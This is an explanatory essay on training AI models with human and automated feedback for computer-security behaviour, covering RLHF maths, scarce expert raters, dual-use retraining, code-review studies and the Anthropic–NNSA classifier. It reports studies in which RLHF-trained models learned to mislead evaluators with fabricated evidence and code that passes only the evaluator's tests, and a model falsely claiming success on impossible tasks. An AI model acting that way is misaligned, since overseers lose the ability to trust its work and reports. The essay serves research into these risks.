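# Training AI models on scarce security expertise, and the risk that well-funded actors turn the same training to harmful or narrow ends

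## How human feedback trains a model, and two arguments about its limits

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts an AI model using people's judgments of its answers. People called raters compare pairs of answers, and each recorded judgment (such as "answer A is safer than answer B") is called a label. A second model learns from these labels to predict which answer raters would pick, and the developer then trains the first model further to produce more answers that the second model scores highly. Companies use RLHF and related methods to make chatbots helpful and polite and to make them refuse requests for help with crimes.

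Using RLHF in computer security raises two worries. The first is that there may be too few qualified raters to teach models safe behaviour in the field. Most people can tell which of two letters of apology reads better, but far fewer can tell which of two programs would let an intruder in, or whether a request for attack code is one that a company's own security tester would make. The second is that RLHF rewards whatever its raters approve, so someone with money and other aims could use it to make a model more dangerous or to make it serve a narrow interest.

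*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea of training models on human feedback to revealed preference theory, the part of economics that infers what people want from what they choose. The modern form dates from 2017, when Christiano and colleagues trained programs on Atari games using people's preferences between pairs of recorded attempts. It became widely known through ChatGPT in late 2022. The method is attractive because recognising good behaviour is usually easier than demonstrating it or writing down a formula for it.

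### The three steps

A language model first learns to predict the next fragment of text across a large part of the internet, and at that point it does little but continue text. In an example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base completed "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with the right name, then continued with text about gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, a Llama model that the Allen Institute for AI trained further, gave the name and the dates of his two terms and stopped. Developers teach the question-and-answer format mainly through supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, and then apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to the fine-tuned model.

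The first step is to collect comparisons. The model writes two or more answers to a prompt, and a rater picks the best one. Casper and colleagues represent the feedback as a function of the rater, the example and random noise, which accounts for raters' inconsistency. Lambert reports that the comparisons for InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose training method became standard, covered about 33,000 prompts.

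Next, the developer fits a reward model, which is a model that predicts the score a rater would give. It is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with one extra part that turns a prompt and an answer into a single number. Raters have only given choices, though, and no numbers, so something has to connect the two. That something is a formula from a 1952 paper by the statisticians Bradley and Terry:

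P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. The formula gives 50% when the scores are equal, 73% for a gap of 1, 88% for a gap of 2 and 95% for a gap of 3. Adding ten points to every score doesn't change the result, because the formula depends only on the gap.

Fitting means adjusting the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. For each label, the training program computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the rater's choice, and it works to lower the average loss. If the reward model scores A one point above B, the loss is 0.31 when the rater picked A and 1.31 when the rater picked B, and the correction is larger in the second case. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains that the formula also assumes preferences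 fit on one scale. If a group of raters prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can agree with all three preferences.

In the last step, the model answers a fresh set of prompts (about 31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Because no human rates these answers, a limited number of human labels can shape behaviour on prompts that no rater saw. However, mistakes in the reward model also get into the final model, since training hard against an imperfect score can raise the score while true quality falls (over-optimisation).

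To limit that damage, developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The quantity they maximise is

average score − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Here it is the logarithm of the ratio between the trained model's probability of giving an answer and the starting model's, averaged over the trained model's answers. It is zero if training has changed nothing. A larger weight β keeps the model closer to its starting point, which limits how far the optimiser can change it to raise the score. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the penalty as a way to keep the model close to its training distribution. A reward model's scores are less trustworthy on answers very different from those it was trained on.

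### A refusal, worked through

Suppose a model receives one harmful request and can either refuse or comply. Before training, it does each half the time. The reward model scores refusal 1 and compliance 0, and β is 0.5. How often will the model refuse after ideal training?

The penalised objective has an exact solution, which *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits to Rafailov and colleagues (2023). The best probability for each answer is proportional to its starting probability multiplied by e^(score/β). Refusal gets a weight of 0.5 × e², about 3.69, and compliance gets 0.5 × e⁰, which is 0.5. The best probability of refusal is therefore 3.69 / 4.19, or about 88%.

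The optimum stops short of 100% refusal, even though refusal is the better-scoring answer, because the last few points of refusal add more to the penalty than to the average score. At the starting point, the average score is 0.5 and the penalty is zero, so the total is 0.5. A model that always refuses has an average score of 1 and a penalty of 0.35, for a total of 0.65. At 88% refusal, the total is 0.72.

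The answer also depends heavily on β and on the starting model. With β at 2 the optimum is only 62% refusal, and with β at 0.1 the model complies about once in 22,000 tries. If β stays at 0.5 but the starting model refuses just 1% of the time, the same reward raises refusal only to about 7%. Real training involves an enormous number of possible answers and reaches the optimum only roughly, so these percentages don't predict how any actual model will behave. They do illustrate the formula's inputs, which are a starting model, a set of scores and a weight. With β at 0.5 and the original starting model, swapping the two scores makes the optimum 88% compliance.

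Rafailov and colleagues also rearranged the solution to get direct preference optimisation, which trains the model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. This saves computing and engineering work, but the method still needs the labels.

### Labels without raters

AI feedback means labels that a model produces, usually by following rules or examples that people wrote. Human judgement then enters mainly through those rules and examples, which the model can apply to as many answers as the developer will pay for.

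An automatic check is a program that scores an answer without human judgement. For example, a test suite runs code and compares the results with the expected ones, while a static analyser searches source code for known patterns of vulnerability without running it. The check's score can replace the reward model's score in the last step of training.

Feedback-based training here means training on any of these signals, whether the judge is a person, a model or a program. The balance among them has shifted since InstructGPT. Lambert describes RLHF as one part of a longer process of further training, alongside supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers, and leading models now go through many rounds. The recipe for Tülu 3 used around a million preference pairs and then about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers, mainly to strengthen core skills such as mathematics.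 DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, learned mostly from problems with checkable solutions, but its developers still used preference-based reward models in the final stage for general use. Automatic checks work where a program can recognise success, but no such program is available for much of what people mean by safe or appropriate conduct, so the judgement has to come from another source.

### What "safe" means in security

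"Safe behaviour" means at least three different things in this field, and there may be enough raters for one but far too few for another.

A model should decline harmful requests. If a user asks for ransomware to lock a hospital's files, the rater only needs to recognize that the request is harmful and check whether the model refused. If the request is less blatant, or the harm depends on a technical detail, the rater needs to know more about security.

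A model should also help legitimate defenders, which it cannot do if it refuses every request to avoid the harmful ones. A security analyst may want an explanation of how a piece of malware spreads, or working attack code to test whether a patch holds. *Identifying and Mitigating the Security Risks of Generative AI* (Barrett, Boyd and colleagues, 2024), a monograph on a workshop held at Google in June 2023, describes an analyst who uploads everything known about a threat and asks for a summary, which is useless or even harmful if the model invents facts. Someone rating such an answer has to judge whether it is accurate and useful to a professional, and often whether it would help a criminal as much.

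Finally, a model should write code without vulnerabilities, which can cause harm even when nobody has bad intentions. A programmer might ask for a login page, get one that works, and not notice that it also lets strangers read the database. Barrett and colleagues observed that models trained on programming forums such as StackOverflow learn to produce insecure code, and they wanted models whose suggestions a developer could accept without being a security expert. Raters training such a model have to spot the flaws that the developer would miss.

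### The bottleneck argument

The worry about scarce raters can be put as an argument with four premises.

1. Only experts can judge some of the answers that matter for safety.
2. Experts have few hours to give to the work.
3. Training needs more labels than those hours yield.
4. Nothing else can supply the labels.

If all four premises hold, feedback-based training cannot ensure the behaviours that depend on those answers. Because the first premise covers only "some" answers, the argument has to be made separately for each behaviour. It might succeed for secure code and fail for refusals, or the other way round.

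The claim that only experts can judge is about ability, and Casper and colleagues support a general version of it. They list people's poor judgement of difficult tasks, even with perfect information and plenty of time, as a fundamental limitation, meaning one that better practice within RLHF can ease but never fully remove. They put the trade-off between the cost and quality of labels in the same class. But a task that ordinary raters judge poorly may be routine for a specialist. If specialists judged it poorly too, that would be a different and worse problem than a shortage of specialists.

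If training a behaviour takes N expert labels, each label takes t hours, and experts can give H hours in all, then expert time is short when N × t is greater than H. Barrett and colleagues noted a lack of cybersecurity professionals serious enough for the White House to have raised it, which is evidence about H. The totals for known recipes are only loose evidence about N. InstructGPT's 33,000 prompts and Tülu 3's million pairs covered a wide range of subjects, so they don't show how many labels a model needs for one narrow security behaviour.

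The claim that nothing else can supply the labels is the most sweeping, because it has to rule out AI feedback, automatic checks and every mixture of these with a small amount of expert work. Some alternatives had already come up at the 2023 workshop. Barrett and colleagues suggested dividing labelling between people and models and looking for agreement between them. For secure code, they suggested training on feedback from a compiler, the program that translates source code into a form a machine can run. If any such source gives good enough labels for a behaviour, the argument fails for that behaviour, however scarce the experts are.

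The conclusion also concerns only one kind of safeguard. Barrett and colleagues treated RLHF as the first of several lines of defence, followed by filters that catch bad inputs and outputs once the model is in use, and by red teaming, in which people deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses. If training fails to make a model safe in some respect, a working filter could still catch the bad inputs or outputs.

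### The dual-use argument

The other worry is that the training method, like many technologies, can be used for harm as well as good. The process for making ammonia in bulk gave farmers modern fertiliser and also led to chemical weapons in the First World War. Encryption protects stored files, but ransomware also uses it to lock them. Barrett and colleagues called this the dual-use dilemma and organised their workshop around it. They were mostly concerned with what attackers could do with generative AI, such as writing convincing fraudulent emails or malware, whereas the argument here is about how models are trained.

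1. The method is indifferent to what it rewards.
2. A well-funded actor can buy what it needs to use the method.
3. Some such actors have reason to reward harm or a narrow interest.
4. Nothing outside the method reliably stops them.

From these it follows that some well-funded actors can, and probably will, use feedback-based training to make models harmful or partisan.

The refusal example illustrates the argument that the same training method can serve any goal. The formula treats the score only as a number, so the calculation is the same whether the score measures safety, sales or sabotage. In practice, the method might not work equally well for every goal, since some behaviours could be much harder to train in than their opposites.

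Here, a well-funded actor is a state, company or group that can pay for large-scale further training, even if it cannot build a leading model from scratch. Further training can cost far less than building the underlying model. Lambert reports that DeepSeek used about 147,000 graphics-processor hours on the reinforcement learning for R1, roughly 5% of the 2.8 million used on the model underneath. He adds that the computing devoted to further training has grown dramatically since, so the ratio is not fixed. The actor also needs a model to start from, engineers, and its own labels.

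Motive is the least technical premise. It covers both a criminal group that wants a model to write malware and a government or company that wants a model to take its side. Those are different harms, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. China's 2023 rules for public AI services are an early sign that states care what models say. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (Christodorescu, Craven and colleagues, 2024), the report of a follow-up workshop, says that under these rules a provider whose model produces illegal content must notify the authorities, suspend the service and retrain or otherwise change the model.

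Filters and red teams do little to stop such an actor, because they protect a model only if its owner chooses to use them. The obstacles would have to come from laws, companies that control access to their models, suppliers of computing power, or staff who refuse to do the work.

The first argument, that there is too little expert judgement to go round, is in tension with the second, that money can buy whatever the training needs. They can both be true if harmful or partisan training needs less expert judgement than safe training does. Training a model to stop refusing may need only raters who can see that it complied. A bad actor who wants to make the model better at breaking into systems may face the same shortage of experts as everyone else, unless a program can check whether the attack worked.

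## Security judgements that ordinary raters get wrong

The bottleneck argument starts from the claim that only experts can judge some of the answers that matter for safety. To test that claim, we count a judgement as expert-only if specialists give reliable labels but careful non-experts do not, even with enough time, clear instructions and all the relevant information.

This excludes three similar kinds of judgement. If a programmer can get the answer right after an hour with the documentation, the judgement is only slow, and a developer can pay for the hour. If specialists contradict each other, the judgement is contested, and hiring more of them doesn't produce a dependable label. If raters agree on the facts but differ over how much risk is acceptable, the question is one of values, and a security qualification gives a rater no special authority on it.

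Casper and colleagues make a similar distinction, classing mistakes from haste, inattention or missing information as tractable, meaning better practice can deal with them. They cite a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues as evidence that time isn't always enough. In that study, people checking a model's summaries missed over half of the critical errors even with no time limit.

Ordinary raters can also get a judgement right when nobody can write down a rule for it. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, calls a task "fuzzy" if it lacks clear criteria for success. Spotting a bus in a photograph is fuzzy in this sense, and almost anyone can do it. The problem is with fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong.

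Systematic errors are worse than random ones because a developer can't vote them away. Suppose three raters independently check a program, and each has probability p of spotting its flaw. The probability that a majority spots it is

p² × (3 − 2p)

If three raters each have a 65% chance of finding a flaw independently, a majority finds it 72% of the time, but if each has a 21% chance, a majority finds it only 11% of the time, so voting makes the label worse. The developer could instead reject any program that a single rater flags. That would raise the chance of catching the flaw from 21% to 51%, but it would also reject every sound program that any rater flags by mistake.

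### Flaws in code

An obvious SQL injection is the easiest flaw for raters to recognise. SQL is a language for querying databases. If a program builds a query by pasting in whatever a user typed, the user can type SQL that changes what the query does. An expert spots the pasted-in text at once, and so do many ordinary programmers, because textbooks cover the attack.

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, measured how many developers miss a vulnerability when reviewing code. They asked 146 people, most of them working in software, to review about 140 lines of Java code for managing staff holidays. For 80 of them, the code contained an SQL injection vulnerability. For the other 66, it accepted a negative number that would benefit the user unfairly. The researchers didn't mention security until after the first review. They then told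 everyone that the code had a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let those who had missed it look again.

In the first review, 52 of the 80 reviewers found the SQL injection, and 13 more found it after the warning. Only 14 of the 66 found the negative number, and just 7 more found it after the warning. The second review helps to separate inattention from inability. Nearly half of those who had missed the SQL injection found it once they knew something was wrong, but most of those who had missed the negative number still couldn't.

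Non-experts may also be able to catch the negative number, since checking for it takes no advanced knowledge, only the habit of asking what a dishonest user might type. The participants who missed it blamed inattention, or a focus on other aspects of the code, more often than a lack of knowledge. Eight of them had found an ordinary bug and mistaken it for the vulnerability.

In a later experiment, reported in *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) told some reviewers from the start to look for security problems. The code under review registered users of a web service and had two flaws. It protected passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break quickly, and it copied a user's password and email address into a log file when a database error occurred. Of 33 reviewers with no special instructions, 7 found the MD5 problem and 1 found the leak into the log. Of 41 told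 to look for security problems, 25 found the MD5 problem and 19 found the leak.

| Flaw | Found without a hint | Found with a hint | Kind of hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 65% | 81% | Warning before a second look |
| Unchecked negative number | 21% | 32% | Warning before a second look |
| Passwords protected with MD5 | 21% | 61% | Instruction to a separate group |
| Password copied into a log | 3% | 46% | Instruction to a separate group |

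Other groups got a checklist as well as the instruction, but it made no significant difference, even when it had only seven items and the researchers had written it for that code. More than half of the people with the short list missed the leak even though the list covered it, so it is hard to blame the instructions. Two security engineers who tried the task while the researchers were preparing it found both flaws without being told about them. Two people are too few to establish how reliable experts are, and the other participants were volunteers rewarded with a five-dollar donation to charity, so some may have been less careful than a paid rater would be.

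When Braz and Bacchelli (2022) asked developers what they focus on in code review, only 9 named security. After the survey brought it up, 111 said they always consider it. This large effect of mentioning security matters for RLHF, where raters often choose the better answer overall. A rater who prefers the tidier of two programs may never have considered whether either is safe. AI developers can partly fix this by adding one sentence to the raters' instructions.

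A subtle misuse of cryptography is harder to spot, because the program still works. When a program connects securely to a server, the server presents a certificate, a digital document that ties its cryptographic key to a name. The program has to check that the certificate is genuine and that the name on it belongs to the intended server. If it skips the name check, an attacker with a genuine certificate for some other site can intercept the connection. An ordinary test won't reveal the omission, because the test has no attacker and the right server answers, so the expert has to notice that the check is missing from the code.

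Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, asked 44 professional developers to write a secure connection to a server in Java, half of them using GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. The developers knew that the researchers would assess security. All 44 connections worked, but none checked the server's name, and 37 also used an outdated version of the security protocol or did not specify a version. Only 4 of the 44 developers disagreed that they had solved the task securely. They may have been generous because they were judging their own work, and a separate reviewer might do better, but a rater with the same gaps in knowledge would have passed the same code.

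TechBeacon's *3 application security fundamentals every developer should know* describes a contest in which teams built programs and then attacked each other's. Conceptual errors, such as failing to choose a random initialisation vector, were among the most common problems. The vector is a fresh value that stops identical messages from looking identical once encrypted. Messages still encrypt and decrypt correctly without a random one, so a functional test would miss this error too.

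Written knowledge may help ordinary raters close some of the gap with experts. In a small user study for *Vul-RAG* (2024), a system that uses a language model to find vulnerabilities, six C and C++ developers judged ten pieces of code. They were right 60% of the time when they saw the code and the system's verdict, and 77% when they also saw an explanation of the relevant kind of vulnerability. The study was so small that this difference amounts to about five judgements. If the result holds up in larger studies, some judgements that seem to need an expert may only need an explanation that an expert wrote beforehand.

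### Experience and expertise

AI developers who want expert labels also have to work out who the experts are, and years in the job are a poor guide. Edmundson and colleagues (2013) tested this in an early experiment, which Braz and colleagues cite as evidence that manual review finds relatively few vulnerabilities. Edmundson's team hired 30 developers to manually review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities of three types: SQL injection, cross-site scripting (which lets an attacker run code in another visitor's browser) and cross-site request forgery (which tricks a visitor's browser into sending a request the visitor didn't intend).

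None of the 30 reviewers found all seven vulnerabilities, and the more experienced ones weren't necessarily more accurate or effective. Reviewers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, possibly because some people flag more of everything. If so, counting a rater's correct finds would partly measure how readily they flag code. A developer choosing raters would need to test them on safe code as well.

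Newer work gives some support to the finding about experience. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) compared professional engineers who had learned to program before AI assistants with those who had adopted them mid-career or used them from the beginning. An engineer's group didn't reliably predict how secure their work was. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026), a study of developers using Google's Gemini, found no significant effect of security experience on the security of their code. Writing safe code and judging someone else's are different skills, so neither result shows how well experienced people would label code.

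Some kinds of experience seem to help. In the 2021 experiment, people who often reviewed code, and people who thought about vulnerabilities while programming, were more likely to find the flaw in the first review, while years as a professional developer had no significant effect. It would therefore be better to define an expert as someone who has passed a test on known flaws. That could shrink the pool of raters, since many senior engineers would fail, but it could also let in juniors who pass.

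### When training works against the rater

These experiments treat a rater's ability as fixed, but it may not be in RLHF, because the training can reward convincing mistakes as well as correct answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens without anyone intending it. The models tested had about seven billion parameters and were far weaker than today's leading systems, so the exact rates are of historical interest.

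In one task, a model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The researchers hired 35 people through the freelance platform Upwork to judge the answers. These evaluators had the passage and three minutes to decide which option was right. In the other task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program solved a coding problem, and they could write tests and run the program. Each task used 250 questions, and the evaluators didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

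RLHF raised the evaluators' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but hardly improved the answers. Evaluators also accepted wrong answers as correct more often. On the reading task, this false-positive rate rose from 41% to 65% when the reward model was trained on human judgements of similar arguments, and from 47% to 70% when it was trained on general chatbot preferences. On the coding task, it rose from 30% to 48%. The students evaluating the code spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they weren't putting in less effort.

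When the trained model was wrong on the reading task, it made up more plausible evidence than the untrained model did and argued more consistently for its false conclusions. Its incorrect programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the obvious errors that people look for first. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the tests in the original benchmark. The untrained model's program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58% of the benchmark tests.

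The researchers had too few human labels to train a reward model for the coding experiment, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest benchmark tests. They chose this substitute because people in a pilot wrote only two or three simple tests each. It matched the evaluators' verdicts about as well as the evaluators matched one another (a correlation of 0.59, against 0.63). It imitates a hurried rater reasonably well, but the coding result needs some care because this isn't quite the reward that standard RLHF would have learned.

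It also isn't clear that the people in the study lacked ability. The passages ran to about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), which might take 15 minutes to read, but the evaluators had three. The benchmark's correct answers came from small groups of people with no time limit. By the definition above, the reading task was slow but not expert-only. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare evaluators of different ability, so the study doesn't show how much better a specialist would have resisted.

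The study gives reason to expect that a rater who is good enough at the start of training may not be good enough by the end. If raters catch SQL injections but overlook missing name checks, training will tend to remove the SQL injections and leave the rest. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the model's answers improved and its mistakes misled people far less often, which suggests that the reward caused the problem.

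Bowkis and colleagues later extended the idea to AI systems that do safety research. They argue that after training on human approval, the mistakes that remain are mostly those that reviewers are least likely to catch. They did not test this with a new experiment, but they cite figures from more recent models. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. They add that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch, but expect that to change as the tasks become harder to check.

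### Requests that depend on who is asking

Judging whether to answer a request can be harder than judging whether code has a flaw. The flaw exists whether or not anyone notices it, but the decision about the request depends partly on information outside its text.

A network scanner is a program that lists the machines on a network and the services they offer. Defenders use scanners to find forgotten machines before someone else does, while attackers use them to look for a way in. An expert asked to judge a request for a scanner knows that basic ones are free and widely used, so writing another gives an attacker little new capability. The expert might also notice that a request asks for scans slow enough to escape monitoring, a detail whose significance an ordinary rater could miss. But even the expert can't tell from the request whether the user has permission to scan the network.

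Casper and colleagues call this kind of gap partial observability. In their example, people trained a robot hand by rating flat images of its movements. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, where it seemed to be grasping the object. Better-qualified raters looking at the same images would have had the same blind spot.

Experts who agree on all the technical facts can therefore still disagree on the label. Suppose a share q of the people sending a request mean harm. Answering does more good than harm if

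(1 − q) × B > q × H

where B is the benefit to an honest user and H is the extra harm a dishonest one could do with the answer. If H is 20 times B, the break-even point is q = 1/21, or just under 5%. An expert who guesses that 3% of the senders are malicious will want the model to answer, and one who guesses 7% will want it to refuse. Knowledge of scanners helps with H. It helps much less with q, and how to weigh the two sides is partly a question of values.

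The best objection to treating expert labels as the truth is that experts may disagree about some security requests. If they do, the labels would be unreliable even with plenty of experts, and a reward model trained on one expert's answers will copy that person's guesses about the people making the requests.

How far experts split is a matter for measurement, and a simple percentage of agreement can flatter them. Researchers often use kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

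κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two experts each approve 90% of requests, choosing at random, they will agree 82% of the time and their kappa will be zero. If they agree 91% of the time with the same approval rates, kappa is 0.5.

Two researchers with four years of security experience reached a very high kappa, 0.97, when each checked the developers' code for Mousavi and colleagues. They had the finished code and a written list of misuses to mark as present or absent. A dual-use request comes with no such list, and the fact that would decide it may be missing, so this result doesn't show how often experts would agree about the scanner.

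Developers can reduce some of this disagreement without finding better experts. They can give raters context, such as that the model serves a company's own security team, or set a policy on which features a scanner may have. With a policy, the developer decides the value question for the raters. That may be the right approach, but agreement among raters then shows only that they can follow the policy, not that it is wise.

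A series of harmless-looking questions is hard to judge because the rater lacks context and needs expertise to see the pattern. Someone might ask which control software a water company named in a public tender, how engineers log in to it from home, which old versions have known weaknesses, and how quickly operators notice a fault. Each answer could come from a manual or a news report, but together they make up much of the preparation for an attack. An expert would recognise that the questions follow the order in which intruders work. A student writing about the safety of water supplies might ask the same things, so the expert would have reason to be suspicious but no proof.

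Neither an ordinary rater nor an expert can tell that a user's questions add up to an intrusion if they see only one question at a time. Both need the whole conversation, which costs more to read and label. Casper and colleagues note that with a limited budget, including long conversations means getting less feedback or worse feedback, and that either tends to make RLHF less effective in such conversations. Given the whole conversation and a description of how intrusions usually proceed, a careful non-expert might do quite well. But if the user spreads the questions over several accounts, a rater who reads one conversation at a time can't connect them.

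### Which behaviours need experts

Ordinary raters mostly get refusals right, since they can recognise blatantly harmful requests. Experts are useful on borderline requests, where they can judge how much an answer would add to an attacker's abilities, but the final label may still depend on facts and values that they can't supply.

The premise is stronger for helping legitimate defenders, because a rater who doesn't know the field has little to check a fluent malware analysis against. Even in the reading experiment, where evaluators had the source text, they accepted most of the trained model's false answers. More time would help where a trustworthy source exists, but the only source for a new piece of malware may be its code, which the rater has to be able to read.

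Only some security flaws in code need an expert to catch them. Programmers who know to look for textbook SQL injection can catch most of it, and better instructions or training would probably help them catch more. Of the four cases, the missing name check most clearly needs an expert, because working programmers given a security task left the check out every time and seldom doubted the result. Even there, the expertise is mainly knowing that the check should exist. Once an expert has written that down, a less qualified person may be able to look for it, but the checklist experiment is a reason to test this before relying on it.

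## How many experts and hours there are for the work

The bottleneck argument's second premise is that experts have few hours to give to labelling. This may be because few people have the skill, or because those who have it don't want to label. Secrecy may also keep most of them away from the material. And labels can go out of date as threats and policies change, so experts have to judge the same kind of answer again. These causes need different remedies. Higher pay can attract a skilled person who dislikes the work, but it can't give anyone a security clearance.

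### People with the skill

The best-known figures for a shortage come from ISC2, a non-profit association that certifies security professionals and surveys them every year. Its *Employers Must Act Cybersecurity Workforce Growth Stalls as Skills Gaps Widen* (2024) put the world's cybersecurity workforce at 5.5 million and the number needed at 10.2 million, a gap of about 4.8 million. Over the previous year, the workforce had grown by 0.1% and the gap by 19%.

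ISC2 (2025) describes the gap as the number of additional people that organisations are perceived to need, estimated from survey answers and other data. This differs from the number of vacancies, since a team can need ten more people in this sense while its employer plans to hire none. *Mind the Gaps*, in the trade magazine *Security Management*, reports that job postings fell in several countries while the gap grew, which is a reason to treat the gap with caution.

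ISC2 published no workforce gap figure for 2025. Its *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025) explains that respondents now rank the need for critical skills above the need for more people. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Skills Shortages Trump Headcount as Critical Cyber Challenge*, 59% reported critical or significant skills shortages, up from 44% a year earlier. Application security, the speciality closest to judging whether code is safe, was named by 28%. A 2026 SANS Institute survey of almost 1,000 people also found that skills gaps had overtaken headcount as the main complaint. ISC2 sells certificates and SANS sells courses, so both have a financial interest in that finding.

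Part of the shortage is due to employers' lack of money. ISC2 (2025) surveyed 16,029 people and found that 33% worked for organisations without the resources to staff their teams adequately, 29% worked for organisations that couldn't afford the skills they needed, and 24% reported layoffs. An AI company with more to spend could hire some of the people those employers can't afford.

These surveys don't count the people who could label a model's answers reliably. The 5.5 million include specialists in compliance and risk who may never read attack code. But if only one in a thousand could do the work, a deliberately pessimistic guess, that would still leave 5,500 people.

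### People willing to label

Mercor, a San Francisco company, recruits specialists for AI laboratories. Its closest match to expert labelling is *informatics security consultant* (2026), a May notice advertising $100 to $150 an hour for a "Cybersecurity Labeling Expert". The expert would read flagged AI conversations about topics such as ransomware and exploits, decide whether the user was doing security research or meant harm, and label the conversations to train safety classifiers. Candidates needed hands-on experience of attacking systems or analysing malware, but could be early in their careers.

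Other notices put the range at roughly $50 to $250 an hour:

- Mercor's *AI Security Analyst Remote $111/hr* (2026) offered $50 to $111 for attacking models and annotating their failures.
- Mercor's *Cybersecurity Expert* offered $80 to $90 to senior staff with at least five years' experience, who would write test scenarios and marking schemes.
- A second notice under the title Mercor's *informatics security consultant* (2026) offered $85 to $140 for engineers who defend networks.
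- Mercor's *Cybersecurity Research Expert* offered $200 to $250 for people with several marks of distinction, such as a place on a top hacking-contest team or the discovery of flaws in widely used software.

The senior staff would earn less than an early-career labeller with experience of attacks, so years of service don't determine pay here. Mercor also pays for some work by the task. Its *information security analyst* (2026) offered $1,750 to $2,150 per completed task, or about 12 to 14 hours' pay at $150 an hour.

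An advertised rate shows what a buyer will pay, but not how many good candidates accept. The labelling notice required a CV and an AI-run interview but listed no test on known flaws, so it may have let in people who have the background but label badly. Experts do seem to wait for work sometimes, though. Mercor's *Cybersecurity Labeling Expert is no longer accepting applications* directs late applicants to a standing pool of software and security engineers, where a suitable project may turn up within a week or after several months. Contrary Research, an investment firm's research arm, puts Mercor's whole network at over 30,000 experts, in fields from medicine to banking.

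### People allowed to see the material

Money helps least in obtaining knowledge that a state keeps secret. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, faced this problem when it wanted to detect users seeking help with nuclear weapons. It worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Department of Energy agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. In August 2025, the two announced a classifier, a program that sorts nuclear conversations into concerning and harmless ones, as Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported. The classifier is a filter on a model already in use, not a form of feedback-based training, but both depend on expert judgement about what counts as harmful.

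According to Anthropic, NNSA staff spent a year attacking Claude models in a secure environment. They then gave Anthropic a list of risk indicators, features that distinguish talk of weapons development from talk of nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency prepared the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could read, and they used it to build the classifier.

Testing the classifier was difficult because the agency couldn't release classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. Anthropic took example prompts from the agency and generated more than 300 artificial ones, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the agency, which checked them against the correct labels. The two sides then refined the classifier and repeated the process.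 The agency's experts could correct a label without revealing the classified reasons for it, and they had hundreds of cases to check instead of tens of thousands.

The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, raised no false alarms and was right 96.2% of the time overall. Since every error was a missed harmful prompt, about 73% of the test prompts must have been harmful. If the test used 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and a classifier with a false-alarm rate of nearly 4% could still raise no false alarms on that many. Real traffic has a very different mix of prompts. If one conversation in 10,000 were harmful, a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce about 105 false flags for every true one.

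The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic ran it on a share of real conversations. It flagged people who were discussing news from the Middle East, and a second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running. Anthropic says the classifier performed well on real traffic but gives no accuracy figure.

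A state can also withdraw its experts for reasons unrelated to their work. In February 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reported that the US government had ordered its agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology in a dispute over military use of Claude. A week later, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) quoted an NNSA spokesperson saying that the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts with the company. The review might not end the nuclear work, but if it did, Anthropic would keep the list of indicators but lose the people who could update it, and it couldn't hire replacements through a recruiter.

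### Labels that go out of date

Some expert labels stay correct for years. For example, a program that fails to check the name on a server's certificate will be just as unsafe next year. Labels for whether a model should help with a request go out of date sooner, because they depend on company policy and on what attackers can already do without help.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes a change in which requests are blocked. Fable 5.1 lets any user look for vulnerabilities in source code, which the safeguards on its predecessor, Fable 5, blocked more often. It still blocks the same search in compiled programs, the form in which attackers more often encounter software. An old label that marked a source-code request as one to refuse could now be wrong, even though the request is the same.

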